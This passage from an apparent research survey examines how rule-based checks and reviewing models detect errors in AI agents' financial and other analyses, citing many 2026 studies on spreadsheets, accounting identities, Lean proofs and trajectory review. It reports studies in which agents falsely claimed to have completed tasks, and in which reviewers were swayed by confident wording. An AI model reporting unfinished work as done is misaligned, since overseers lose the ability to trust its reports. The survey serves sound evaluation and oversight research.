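| Clients' relative trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

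The AI and human medians differ by at most about one percentage point, but the full distributions differ significantly for every quantity except the overall bid-ask spread. Huang and colleagues emphasize that AI estimates vary less than human ones, but in this table that holds for only three of the six quantities. In a second comparison, they matched each analysis to the nearest one in a common set of methods, and the AI estimates varied less on all six. The medians for market efficiency also moved much further apart, to +3.5% for the AI runs and −4.8% for the human teams.

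The runs varied less than the human teams' analyses because the model kept making the same choices. For market efficiency, all 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend. Only 36% of the human teams did so, while 58% averaged relative changes. None of the runs removed or capped extreme values, though about a third of the teams did.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found smaller differences in a social science comparison. It compared 73 human teams with 20 runs each of Codex and Claude Code on the effects of immigration on social-policy outcomes. Both agents' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the human teams' estimates for jobs, unemployment and income differences, but differed from them on a composite scale.

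Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", but take no position on whether the AI or the humans are right. They think the AI runs did better in at least one respect. They argue that averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year biases an estimate downwards. Some of the matched human estimates fall below −100,000% a year. The AI runs did not combine these two steps, and Menkveld (2026), summarizing the paper on his website, calls this a "benevolent type of AI error".

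In his slides discussing the paper at a conference in Singapore in June 2026, O'Donovan (2026) proposed that the researchers separate "AI errors", such as invalid methods, coding mistakes and wrong units, from "AI divergences", which are defensible choices that differ from the most common human one. He also pointed out that some of the consistency across AI runs is mechanical, because the study compares repeated runs of one model with many different people.

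Some cases are clearly errors. While rechecking published studies, one of Gao and Xiao's agents built a faulty placebo test. A placebo test repeats an analysis where no effect should exist, for example at a date when no policy changed, to check whether the method finds one anyway. The agent's version included some of the real effect, so it could not provide that check. Another agent called a procedure a "randomization test" when it was not a valid one. Both tests would have produced plausible numbers, but a reviewing agent caught the mistakes before a human looked at the work.

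Many other cases are disputed. To recheck the ten studies, one agent listed 1,857 possible choices of data, definitions and methods, and a separate agent rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Gao and Xiao then repeated the process with another company's model. The two sets of ratings matched on 66% of the 334 choices that appeared in both lists. Agreement was higher on estimation methods (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%).

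The verdict on a study can depend on these ratings. For one of the ten studies, the first validating agent chose a strict significance test, and none of the 180 valid versions of the analysis passed it. The second model preferred a different test, and 38% of its versions passed.

A reviewing model can also mistake ordinary research for an error. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, the model that labelled failures marked ten runs with a direction or scale error because the agent had reversed a formula after finding that it predicted returns in the opposite direction. A later review withdrew all ten labels because researchers routinely make such reversals.

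### Reviewing a choice that analysts could dispute

When an agent's choice is disputable, the reviewer should first check whether the question settles it. One Amazon test case uses the question "How is the forecast doing for Electronics?" According to the marking notes, the agent should ask which measure, percentile and period the user means. An agent that chooses these without saying so has made a mistake even if it calculates correctly, and a reviewer can flag the missing explanation without rejecting the number.

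If the question allows more than one method, the reviewer should decide which ones are acceptable before seeing their results. Otherwise it may approve the methods that give the answer it expects. Gao and Xiao's agents work in this order, as do the agents in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers. In the 324-paper study, an agent finalizes the list of alternatives before any agent estimates one, and the agents that prepare the data are not allowed to estimate the effect under study.

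The reviewer can then recalculate the result under each acceptable alternative and report how often the conclusion holds. For one of the ten studies, Gao and Xiao found that the conclusion held in 58% of versions that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another acceptable definition. Accepting the conclusion therefore requires accepting the published definition. Gao and Xiao present these figures as measures of sensitivity and caution against treating them as automated verdicts.

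A high share does not prove a conclusion right, either. In another of the studies, 91 of 192 versions supported the published result, but 90 of those 91 failed a placebo test because they showed an "effect" before the event that supposedly caused it.

This work cost $28 to $96 per study and typically took about three hours of agent time. That is affordable for the main conclusion of an important report, but probably not for each of the roughly 50 claims in an investment memo.

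Having agents review and revise one another's work is a poor substitute. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with the SPY data, a round of written AI reviews led 42% of the agents to change their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of the agents that had counted shares switched to dollars. They seem to have copied the examples without settling which measure was better. Human review did more in the original futures experiment. According to O'Donovan, four stages of peer review narrowed the range of the middle half of the estimates by 47%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the agents had only one round of written reviews. Still, agreement among agents that have read each other's work is weak evidence that they are right.

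A reviewer should say more about a disputed choice the more it affects the result. Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment brings in a little under a fifth of revenue with either denominator, so a note naming the one used is enough. The claim that SPY's trading volume rose is true in dollars but false in shares, so the reviewer should insist that the agent specify the unit.

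## What fixed rules can and cannot detect

A program can check some of an agent's work without a language model. In a rule-based check, someone writes a test in advance as code, and the test gives the same result every time it runs on the same data. *FinRule-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of accounting rules, represents each rule r as a function

v_r(T) ∈ {True, False},

which takes a financial table T and returns whether the table satisfies the rule. One such rule might be that total assets equal liabilities plus equity. The benchmark treats the function's output as the correct answer when it grades language models. That works because every error in the benchmark breaks a rule that somebody has already written, which isn't the case for an agent's analysis.

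### What each kind of check proves

The simplest check reruns the agent's calculation. If the results match, the agent's formula and inputs produce the number it reported. Rerunning would catch the sign error in the Citibank answer, but only 2 of the 190 wrong answers that Guan and colleagues classified were slips of this kind. A calculation that uses revenue from the wrong year reruns without an error message and gives the same wrong answer.

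Another check matches each figure to its source. Guan and colleagues' system looks for a quoted passage in the filing, then for the figure within that passage, and discards the quotation if either is missing. An invented quotation therefore fails the check, but the figure in a real quotation may still be for the wrong company or period, or in the wrong unit, as in the Point72 answer.

An accounting identity tests figures against each other. Net income, for instance, should be the same on the income statement and at the start of the cash flow statement. A mismatch means at least one figure is wrong but doesn't show which, and figures that match can both be wrong. Adding $10 million to both assets and equity, for example, leaves the balance sheet balanced. Panda (2026) notes in *FINVERBENCH* that real misstatements often involve several coordinated changes.

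A program can also compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, if one exists. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that rule-based comparisons rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 7% to 14% of the correct answers. On general-science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers. A common cause is a difference in format or notation, such as writing 0.5 for 1/2. Loose rules can accept wrong answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

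A reference used to check work can itself be wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), coding agents rebuilt old software, and a program compared the results with a reference version. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, probably because the reference used a scale factor that the specification had never defined. Agreement among models does not prove the reference wrong, however. In another case, four candidates agreed on a number and the reference was right. Of the 28 defects found in the study's checkers, 24 caused them to reject correct work.

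### What a rule needs

A rule can work only if someone knows in advance the relation it checks, the program has the inputs in a form it can read, and there is a way to tell whether the relation applies to the case.

Guan and colleagues' test for look-ahead meets all three. The relation is that every document the agent cites came out on or before the decision date:

available(d) ≤ as_of, for every cited document d.

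The program takes the publication dates from US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) records and runs the test only if it can establish a decision date.

Companies supply many of the inputs and relations themselves. They tag the figures in their official filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL and also file calculation relationships, which list the items that make up a total. On questions about such data, Guan and colleagues' system made the right decision 97.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a reviewing model. The system accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions, and the rest of its roughly 18 mistakes were rejections of correct answers. Its lead over the reviewing model in the share of accepted claims that were correct was smaller on two other sets of questions, where the only evidence was a passage of text and a table.

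### Fifteen checks and thirty

It can be hard to tell whether a relation applies, even when the inputs are clean numbers. Panda built the FinVerBench dataset from the annual reports of 43 large US companies. Each clean item contains a company's simplified balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, with an average of 37 current-year figures. A program then made 1,942 faulty copies, changing one figure in each, usually by 0.5% to 20%.

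A rule-based verifier tested 15 relations, 11 of them sums within a statement and four of them links between statements. It flagged none of the clean statements and found 1,026 of the errors, or 52.8%:

| Type of error | Errors | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures that should match across statements | 738 | 738 | 100% |
| A single figure changed by a set percentage | 172 | 55 | 32.0% |
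| Sums within a statement | 516 | 160 | 31.0% |
| Consistency with the previous year | 516 | 73 | 14.2% |

The size of an error made almost no difference to whether it was detected. A rule catches any change to a figure it covers, but a figure that no rule covers can be 20% too high without raising a flag. Two of the three types of cross-statement error changed net income on the income statement, so a single comparison with the cash flow statement was enough to catch both. Size mattered only when Panda loosened the tolerance. The verifier found 38.6% of the errors when it ignored discrepancies below 1%, and 21.5% when it ignored those below 5%. It identified the incorrect figure in only 62.6% of the cases it detected.

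Panda then extended the verifier to 30 checks. The extended verifier found every error but also flagged every clean statement, so its paired discrimination fell from 52.8 percentage points to zero.

One rule of the kind that caused this sets capital expenditure equal to cash used in investing. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Cash used in investing also includes acquisitions and the sale of businesses and investments. Of these items, Panda's data contained only capital expenditure, and on clean statements the two sides of the rule could differ by more than 1,000%. The rule is correct for a company whose only investing activity is capital expenditure. For any other company it needs the missing items, and the simplified data doesn't show which kind of company it describes.

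Cisco's statement has a similar gap. Its cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, but its total current assets are $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion is in items the simplified version leaves out, such as prepaid expenses. At Amazon, income before tax minus tax is $60.9 billion, but net income is $77.7 billion, partly because net income includes Amazon's share of the profits of companies it partly owns. Many of the language models Panda tested wrongly flagged gaps like these as errors.

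The first 15 checks raised no false alarms, but Panda restricted them to relations that held exactly in the clean data and discarded companies whose data were inconsistent. Where a company did not report total liabilities, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity, so the balance sheet identity could not fail. The same rules would probably raise some false alarms on raw filings, which contain tagging mistakes and restated figures.

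### Faulty spreadsheets with the right values

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build complete financial spreadsheets from written instructions. In one task, the agent receives a document about a fictional company called Macrohard and must model its profit, balance sheet and cash flow, then calculate the return a buyer would earn over ten years. Managers usually take over such a workbook and change its assumptions, so the formulas have to keep working, and correct final numbers are not enough.

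A reviewing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the agent's workbooks using a list of criteria, a reference solution and a structured description of each workbook. It marked each criterion as pass or fail and explained each failure. Its verdicts matched experts' verdicts in 92% of 408 comparisons. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the criteria experts passed and the criteria they failed, was 0.88.

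The 408 comparisons cover 17 criteria in only 24 workbooks. The reviewing model and the experts disagreed mostly about format, such as readability and borders. They differed on 24 of 192 verdicts about format, but on only 4 of 96 about accuracy and 6 of 120 about formulas. Access to the reference solution probably helped the model.

Two of the errors the reviewing model caught would have passed a comparison of values. In the first, the workbook had to calculate earnings over the previous four quarters, and the agent's formula covered a window that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so close that the result still came out as expected. For example, if a company earns $10 million in each of five consecutive quarters, the first four and the last four both add up to $40 million. The formula would give a wrong total as soon as someone entered a quarter with different earnings.

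The second case was a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. The agent calculated the results outside the spreadsheet and pasted in the numbers. They were correct, but they would not update if a manager changed an assumption. The reviewing model failed the workbook because the pasted numbers hid the logic and made it impossible to audit.

### Which errors more rules would catch

Yen and colleagues use a reviewing model because they think criteria like these are difficult to check with a program. The two cases support only the narrower conclusion that comparing values is not enough, because other programs could catch both errors.

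A spreadsheet file records whether each cell contains a formula or a typed number, so a program can find pasted numbers directly. Yen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 filled 24.7% of the cells in its answer sheets with plain numbers. But some numbers should be typed in, such as an assumed interest rate of 6.5%. The rule therefore needs a list of the cells that should contain formulas, but every agent lays out its workbook differently. To detect the off-by-one window, a program could change one quarter's earnings in both the agent's workbook and the reference, then compare the new totals, but it would first have to find the matching cells.

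The errors that the 15 checks missed are also weaker evidence for using a language model than they seem, because fixed rules with more data could catch many of them. Panda calls the undetected 47% a "verification gap" and treats it as a measure of what a system that understands context could add. But 443 of the 916 missed errors concerned consistency with the previous year. A program that had last year's filing could compare many of those figures directly, though it would raise a false alarm when a company had legitimately restated its accounts. Another 356 concerned sums within a statement, and the calculation relationships that companies file would supply many of the missing items.

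Better rules can outperform models at some tasks. *AutoVerifier* (2026) compares answers with a reference using logic that people can read and edit. It averaged 93.05% accuracy on four benchmarks, higher than the reported results of earlier rule-based and model-based checkers.

Adding rules also adds false alarms, as software testing shows. Gupta and Joshi describe an extended set of tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming problems. Of the programs that the extended tests rejected, 15.3% had passed the original tests, but only about half of that 15.3% turned out to be wrong on inspection. Having a language model write the missing tests doesn't easily solve this. In another study they cover, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair a test suite wrongly rejected a program known to be correct.

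For some errors, the obstacle is not a missing rule but the lack of an agreed relation to test:

| Error | Could a fixed rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| A prior-year balance that differs from last year's filing | Yes, if the program has both filings |
| A total that does not match its components | Yes, if the program has the full list of components |
| A pasted number where a formula belongs | Yes, if the program knows which cells should be calculated |
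| Caterpillar's segment revenue divided by the wrong total | Only if the question or a standard definition fixes the denominator |
| 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations described as "the majority" | Yes for that word, but not for every way of making the same claim |
| The conclusion that Apple's leases put little pressure on its cash | No, because no agreed threshold defines "little pressure" |

Whether something in a spreadsheet is an error can depend on what people will do with it. Suppose cell B1 contains an exchange rate and a formula in row 5 multiplies a price by it: =B5*B1. If someone copies the formula to the next row, the spreadsheet changes B1 to B2 and the calculation uses the wrong cell. Writing $B$1 prevents this. But a formula that nobody will copy doesn't need the dollar signs, so a rule that required them everywhere would flag harmless formulas.

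Yen and colleagues argue that this dependence on context makes a reviewing model necessary. Their results give the argument mixed support, since a model may also misjudge the context. When they injected this error into two correct workbooks, the reviewing model missed it both times, although it caught 50 of the 54 injected errors of all kinds.

Comparing values also cannot show whether a workbook's layout is easy to follow. An analyst can calculate net income by subtracting costs from revenue, or by multiplying the profit on each unit by the number sold, and both are accepted practice. A third workbook can reach the same figure in an order that nobody can follow, and a comparison of values would pass all three.

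People must also decide whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter. Many use 5% as a first rule of thumb, but Panda cites SEC guidance against relying on any numerical threshold alone.

Guan and colleagues are more optimistic about rules. They argue that all five of their categories of financial error are checkable because filing dates, tagged figures, units, calculation relationships and standard definitions provide objective tests. This is plausible once someone has turned the agent's sentence into a metric, company, period, unit and value. They use a language model for that step and acknowledge that a wrong period or unit can affect later checks, but they did not measure how often this happens.

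### Comparison with mathematical proof

Mathematicians can have a program check an entire argument. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Formal proofs meet all three conditions for a rule: the rules of logic are known in advance, the proof is written as code, and the rules apply to every step. A proof that passes is correct unless Lean has a bug. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

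Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one that people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

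This reads "for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". The statement is false because Lean's ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement, but a misstatement that happened to be true could go undetected.

The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

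A written proof can also differ from its formal version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model translating a proof into Lean can change the argument to make Lean accept it. If the statement was translated correctly, the theorem is still proved, but the written argument may contain a mistake. Translation also limits systems that use formal proof to check ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates each answer into formal language and then tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

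Mathematics also requires interpretation, but for a much smaller part of the work. A Lean expert can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading a few lines, however long the proof is. Some theorems require more reading. According to Xena, one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. An investment memo makes about 50 separate claims, and a person or a model has to interpret each one before a rule can check it.

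## What the reviewing model is shown

A reviewing model cannot detect an error that doesn't change any of the text it is given. Suppose a customer-support agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, then sends the customer exactly the same reply it would have sent after checking. A reviewer that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell that the check was skipped.

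Ghafouri states this formally. Let τ₀ be a correct trajectory, τ a copy with one error, and V the view, meaning the part of a trajectory that the reviewer receives. For any reviewer whose verdict depends only on its input,

if V(τ) = V(τ₀), then P(flag | τ) = P(flag | τ₀).

A reviewer cannot detect an error that does not affect what it is shown, even with a stronger model or a better prompt. It needs different material, or tools for looking up what is missing. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, the error left the reply unchanged in 151 pairs. A reviewer shown only the reply gave both members of each of these pairs the same verdict, confidence and explanation.

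Errors in financial analysis usually change the answer. The agent that queried the wrong Walmart table reported a fall in income instead of a rise. But a reviewer that reads only the report has nothing to compare the figure with, so the changed answer hardly helps it detect the error.

### Paired discrimination

Recall can look respectable even when the reviewer cannot see the error. Mohammadi's reviewer, which was shown only the reply, reached recall of 34% to 76%. A rerun two months later used the same model, prompt and text, but a newer version of the software that runs the model, and recall on the same errors fell to between 20% and 26%.

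The reviewer objected to some kinds of case more than others. In the original run, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the customer to a human because the return period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The reviewer therefore had the highest recall on errors injected only into refund cases.

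Paired discrimination, the measure Δ introduced earlier, removes this effect. It can also be written as

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n,

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the reviewer flags only the faulty version, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original. Suppose that in 100 pairs a reviewer flags both versions 50 times, only the faulty version 10 times and only the original 4 times. Its recall is 60%, but Δ is just 0.06. A reviewer that separates every pair correctly has a Δ of 1.

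The measure requires a correct original for every faulty run, so it suits injected errors. For errors that agents make on their own, researchers usually have to compare recall with the false alarm rate on unrelated work.

### Four levels of evidence

Ghafouri used paired discrimination to test how much each kind of evidence helps. The agents worked on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated hospital record system with 100 patient profiles, plus 15 tasks about replacing magnesium and potassium. The agents can look up results and submit orders for medication, tests and referrals.

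Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) reviewed the 416 faulty trajectories and their 193 originals. Ghafouri varied how much of the trajectory they received. These are the average results when the instruction was to check each step:

| What the reviewer received | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | False alarm rate |
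|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus tool results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Reviewers shown only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When the instruction asked for an overall judgement instead of a check of each step, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and Δ was still about zero. This follows from the logic above for errors that left the answer unchanged, but it is an experimental finding for errors that changed the answer. In those cases, the reviewers could see the wrong answer but had no record to check it against.

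The tool calls include the orders, so a reviewer can see a medication dose that is ten times too high, but they omit the laboratory results that justified the orders. This may be why the reviewers still objected to 39% of the correct runs, since an order can look reckless without its justification.

Including the tool results also raised Δ, by 0.39 across all errors and by 0.64 for misreported values, such as a laboratory result that differs from the one in the record. False alarms fell to between 6% and 8% in every condition that included tool results. A reviewer that can see the tool results can confirm that work is correct, which matters as much to an analyst as catching errors.

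Showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning did not help overall and lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The reported differences imply that Δ for these errors was about zero with tool calls alone, 0.63 with the results added, and 0.45 with the reasoning added as well. The drop may occur because an injected false value could also appear in the agent's reasoning. The reviewer would then read an explanation that agreed with the wrong answer, and only the tool result would contradict it.

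Ghafouri tested reviewers without the reasoning only under the instruction to check each step, which weakens this argument for hiding it. When reviewers saw the reasoning and were asked for an overall judgement, Δ for errors that changed the answer was 0.69, about the same as without the reasoning. The harm may therefore come from combining the reasoning with one style of instruction. Changing the instruction while holding the evidence constant moved Δ by at most 0.10.

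The edits do not seem to have revealed the errors, since the harmless edits that Ghafouri included as a control made little difference to the results. Leaving out the 15 added tasks lowered Δ for the full trajectory only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72. But the tasks were short, with at most eight rounds of tool use, and each faulty run contained exactly one error. Of the 34 correct runs with medication orders, 32 followed a script and did not come from an agent.

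### Evidence that reviewers overlook

A reviewer may have the necessary evidence and still not use it. Mohammadi tested this by varying separately what a reviewing model received and what the prompt asked it to do. For errors that left the reply unchanged, the results were:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Received the reply only | Δ = 0 | Δ ≈ 0 |
| Received every step | Δ = 0.69 | Δ = 1.00 |

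Asking a reviewer to check steps it cannot see achieves nothing. When it can see the steps, asking it to check them matters for some errors. The reviewer that was shown the steps but asked only about the reply still caught all 100 refunds that the agent made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

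The reviewer that saw every step was poor at comparing the final reply with those steps. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 correct replies, and Δ for these was only 0.18. In one case, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The reviewer checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences used, it caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 replies. This weakness is a concern for financial reports, where the mistake may be in the last sentence. In the Apple case, "the majority" would be wrong even if every tool call were correct.

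*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a more discouraging result for errors that agents made themselves. The agents handled customer-service requests and sometimes said they had completed a task when the database showed otherwise. Five reviewing models tried to tell these runs from successful ones. Advani scored the reviewers by AUROC, the probability that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

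No reviewer scored above 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five, scored 0.58 with the full trajectory. When Advani removed the agent's closing message, Sonnet's score rose to 0.64, and three of the other four models also improved. Adding the official task specification, which the agent did not have, gave Sonnet 0.63. Advani concludes that the reviewers had the information but relied on confident wording. A simple statistical classifier of words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, scored 0.83 on new tasks, so the text did contain usable clues.

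The reviewing models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the contrast with Ghafouri's results is a reason to be careful with high scores on injected errors. Each error injected in Ghafouri's study contradicted a record or skipped a required step, whereas the agents in Advani's study failed on their own and then described the outcome persuasively.

Reviewing models also have trouble noticing missing content, even when they are shown the whole source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had reviewing models compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version, and the score was the share of pairs in which the reviewer rated the flawed note lower, so random guessing would score 0.5. Eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the note contained an added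 or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing.

Fox and colleagues argue that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to look at. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Two versions of this method caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. An investment memo that leaves out a retailer's comparable sales poses the same problem, and a filing contains far more facts than a consultation.

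The trajectory often contains evidence against an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An independent reviewer could therefore catch many errors just by reading the evidence the agents ignored. However, the runs were labelled by a language model that had the information that all of them had failed. A reviewer in practice has to notice the contradiction without that information.

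### Two business analytics agents at Amazon

The study by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon is closer to financial work. Its two agents, one for demand forecasts and one for warehouse arrival forecasts, write SQL database queries, run calculations and explain the results. Experts prepared 36 test cases for each agent and labelled each answer on five points: the query, tool choice, accuracy, whether the agent understood the question, and whether the data supported its statements. Of the 72 cases, 33 had at least one failure.

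The researchers saved each run and gave it to three evaluation systems. In the first, the reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the full trajectory. In the second, the same model read the agent's response with some added context, such as the query. The third used text comparison and pattern matching instead of a language model.

| | Failures caught (of 33) | Recall | False alarms (of 39 correct cases) | False alarm rate |
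|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with full trajectory | 30 | 90.9% | 4 | 10.3% |
| Model with text only | 29 | 87.9% | 19 | 48.7% |
| Text comparison and patterns | 33 | 100% | 39 | 100% |

The two reviewing models had almost equal recall, but the text-only reviewer flagged nearly half of the correct work. The text comparison flagged every case because open-ended answers rarely match the wording of the expected answers.

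The two reviewers also differed in the kinds of failure they caught, despite their similar recall. Both had the query text, and each caught 89% of the 28 faulty queries the experts recorded, by far the most common kind of failure. The reviewer with the full trajectory caught eight of the nine cases where an agent used the wrong tools and five of the six inaccurate answers. The text-only reviewer caught one of the wrong-tool cases and none of the inaccurate answers.

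Many of the text-only reviewer's false alarms came from checking whether the data supported the answer. It received a description of each tool result instead of the data, so it could not find the figures that the agent cited. It wrongly flagged 52% of supported answers on this point, while the reviewer with the full trajectory flagged none. A reviewer checking an investment memo would have the same problem if it saw a list of the filings the agent had opened but not their contents.

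Pattern matching did better when the researchers wrote patterns for specific mistakes in queries. These patterns caught 92.9% of the demand agent's faulty queries but none of the warehouse agent's. The demand agent's mistakes often had a recognisable form, whereas the warehouse agent's faulty queries looked normal but meant the wrong thing, for instance because a filter lacked part of the value it needed.

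A reviewer can't detect some mistakes without seeing the query. When Zhang and colleagues generated new test questions, they found that the demand agent sometimes tried to read the last letter of a product code in a way the database did not support. The database returned an empty value instead of an error message, so the query matched no rows and the agent reported that it had found no data. A text-only reviewer would have little reason to doubt that answer because it sounds like an honest report of missing data. A claim that a company did "not disclose" a figure can result from the same kind of failure.

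The systems in this comparison also differed in their prompts and scoring methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the evidence shown to the reviewer. Ghafouri's experiment isolates that effect better because it changed the evidence and kept the instructions the same. In both studies, false alarms fell sharply when the reviewer could read the tool results.

### Labels and repeat verdicts in the Amazon study

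The reviewing models also found nine failures that the human expert had passed. Four were the misread forecast calibrations described earlier. The other five were queries that selected part of a database table in a way the marking criteria did not allow. The expert had passed these because they ran and returned correct results. Whether they count as errors depends on whether the reviewer judges the answer or the method.

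The researchers changed all nine labels to "fail" and then measured the reviewing models against the new labels. This is partly circular, because it turned flags that would have counted as false alarms into successes. Without the nine cases, recall falls from 0.91 to 0.88 and the precision of flags from 0.86 to 0.82, while the false alarm rate stays at 13%. That rate does not match the 10.3% in the main results, so the check probably used slightly different counts. The changes are small either way. The check cannot find errors that both the expert and the reviewing models missed, so work containing them still counts as correct.

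The verdicts were not fully repeatable. In a separate test, three reviewing models judged 20 saved runs from each agent five times. On average, all five verdicts agreed in 92% of cases for the text-only system and 82% for the system with full trajectories. The system with full trajectories has more evidence to weigh, and its scores varied most on complicated tasks.

Consistency averaged 82% but varied widely by model and criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict every time on whether the data supported the answer and whether the answer met the user's goal. Qwen3 32B was consistent in only about 20% of cases when judging style. Without that combination, the average is about 88%. Zhang and colleagues advise against letting a single verdict approve or block a new version of an agent, but consider the reviews useful for finding patterns across many cases. The detection rates above use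 the median of three scores, so a single review may be less accurate.

Ghafouri found that repeated verdicts agreed 93.4% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable, because five verdicts are less likely to all match than two. Repeatable verdicts also aren't necessarily accurate. The text comparison gave identical verdicts every time but flagged every correct answer.

### Tool results are not the source

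A full trajectory shows what the agent retrieved, but the agent may have retrieved the wrong data. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial assistant that answered a question about NVIDIA's revenue with sample data for AMD. A program checked each number in the answer against the system's notes, and all of them matched because the notes came from the same AMD data.

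Rajpurohit and colleagues then measured this problem on 60 questions about company filings. They replaced one figure in the relevant passage with a plausible wrong one, for example by multiplying it by 1.18, and had a small model, Mistral-7B, answer from the altered passage. A program caught 35% of the errors when it compared the answer with the altered passage and 77% when it compared the answer with the original. With another small model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, and 40 questions, the rates were 68% and 90%.

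These were simple programs, not reviewing models. The higher figures are upper limits because the program already had the right passage, which a reviewer in practice would have to find. The models were also weak, and even with unaltered passages, Mistral-7B's most common answer was right for only half of the questions. But the difference does not depend on skill. If the answer repeats a wrong figure from the tool result, a reviewer that compares the two will find that they agree.

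*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a reviewer that sees only the supplied text has to rely on its prior assumptions when the text lacks the deciding fact. It may then reject a correct answer only because the answer is unfamiliar. Some reviewers can therefore gather their own evidence.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a reviewer that uses its own tools to check agents that carry out research projects. It works in the same computing environment as the agent and reruns calculations that take little compute when a claim looks suspicious and reading can't settle it. This can expose wrong units, or test data that leaked into training. The records can exceed four million characters, so the reviewer searches them instead of reading everything. It must support its findings with line numbers, file names or exact values, and a program rejects reports that are too vague.

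### What carries over to financial analysis

The same logical limit applies to finance. An investment memo that quotes a figure from the wrong quarter may read just like a correct one, and no model can find the mistake from the prose unless it already knows the right figure. The benefit of tool results should carry over too, because checking a reported debt figure against a table is much like checking a reported laboratory value against a patient's record.

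Detection was lower in the closest financial test, by Guan and colleagues, in which the reviewer read the full trajectory, including the tool results. The reviewer caught only 36% of the wrong answers, while Ghafouri's reviewers caught 84% of the injected errors on average. The false alarm rate was 7%, close to that of Ghafouri's reviewers. The studies used different models and prompts, and the financial errors were the agents' own rather than injected, so the evidence shown to the reviewer is not the only possible cause of the difference in detection.

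What the reviewer is shown is probably part of the reason it misses errors. Most of the wrong answers came from choosing the wrong sources, and the reviewer could not open the tables behind the agent's queries. In the Walmart case, the tool result supports the reported fall, so a reviewer would have to infer that the right figure is in another table. For the Point72 question, the reviewer would need the filings of the group's other members, which the agent's search may never have returned.

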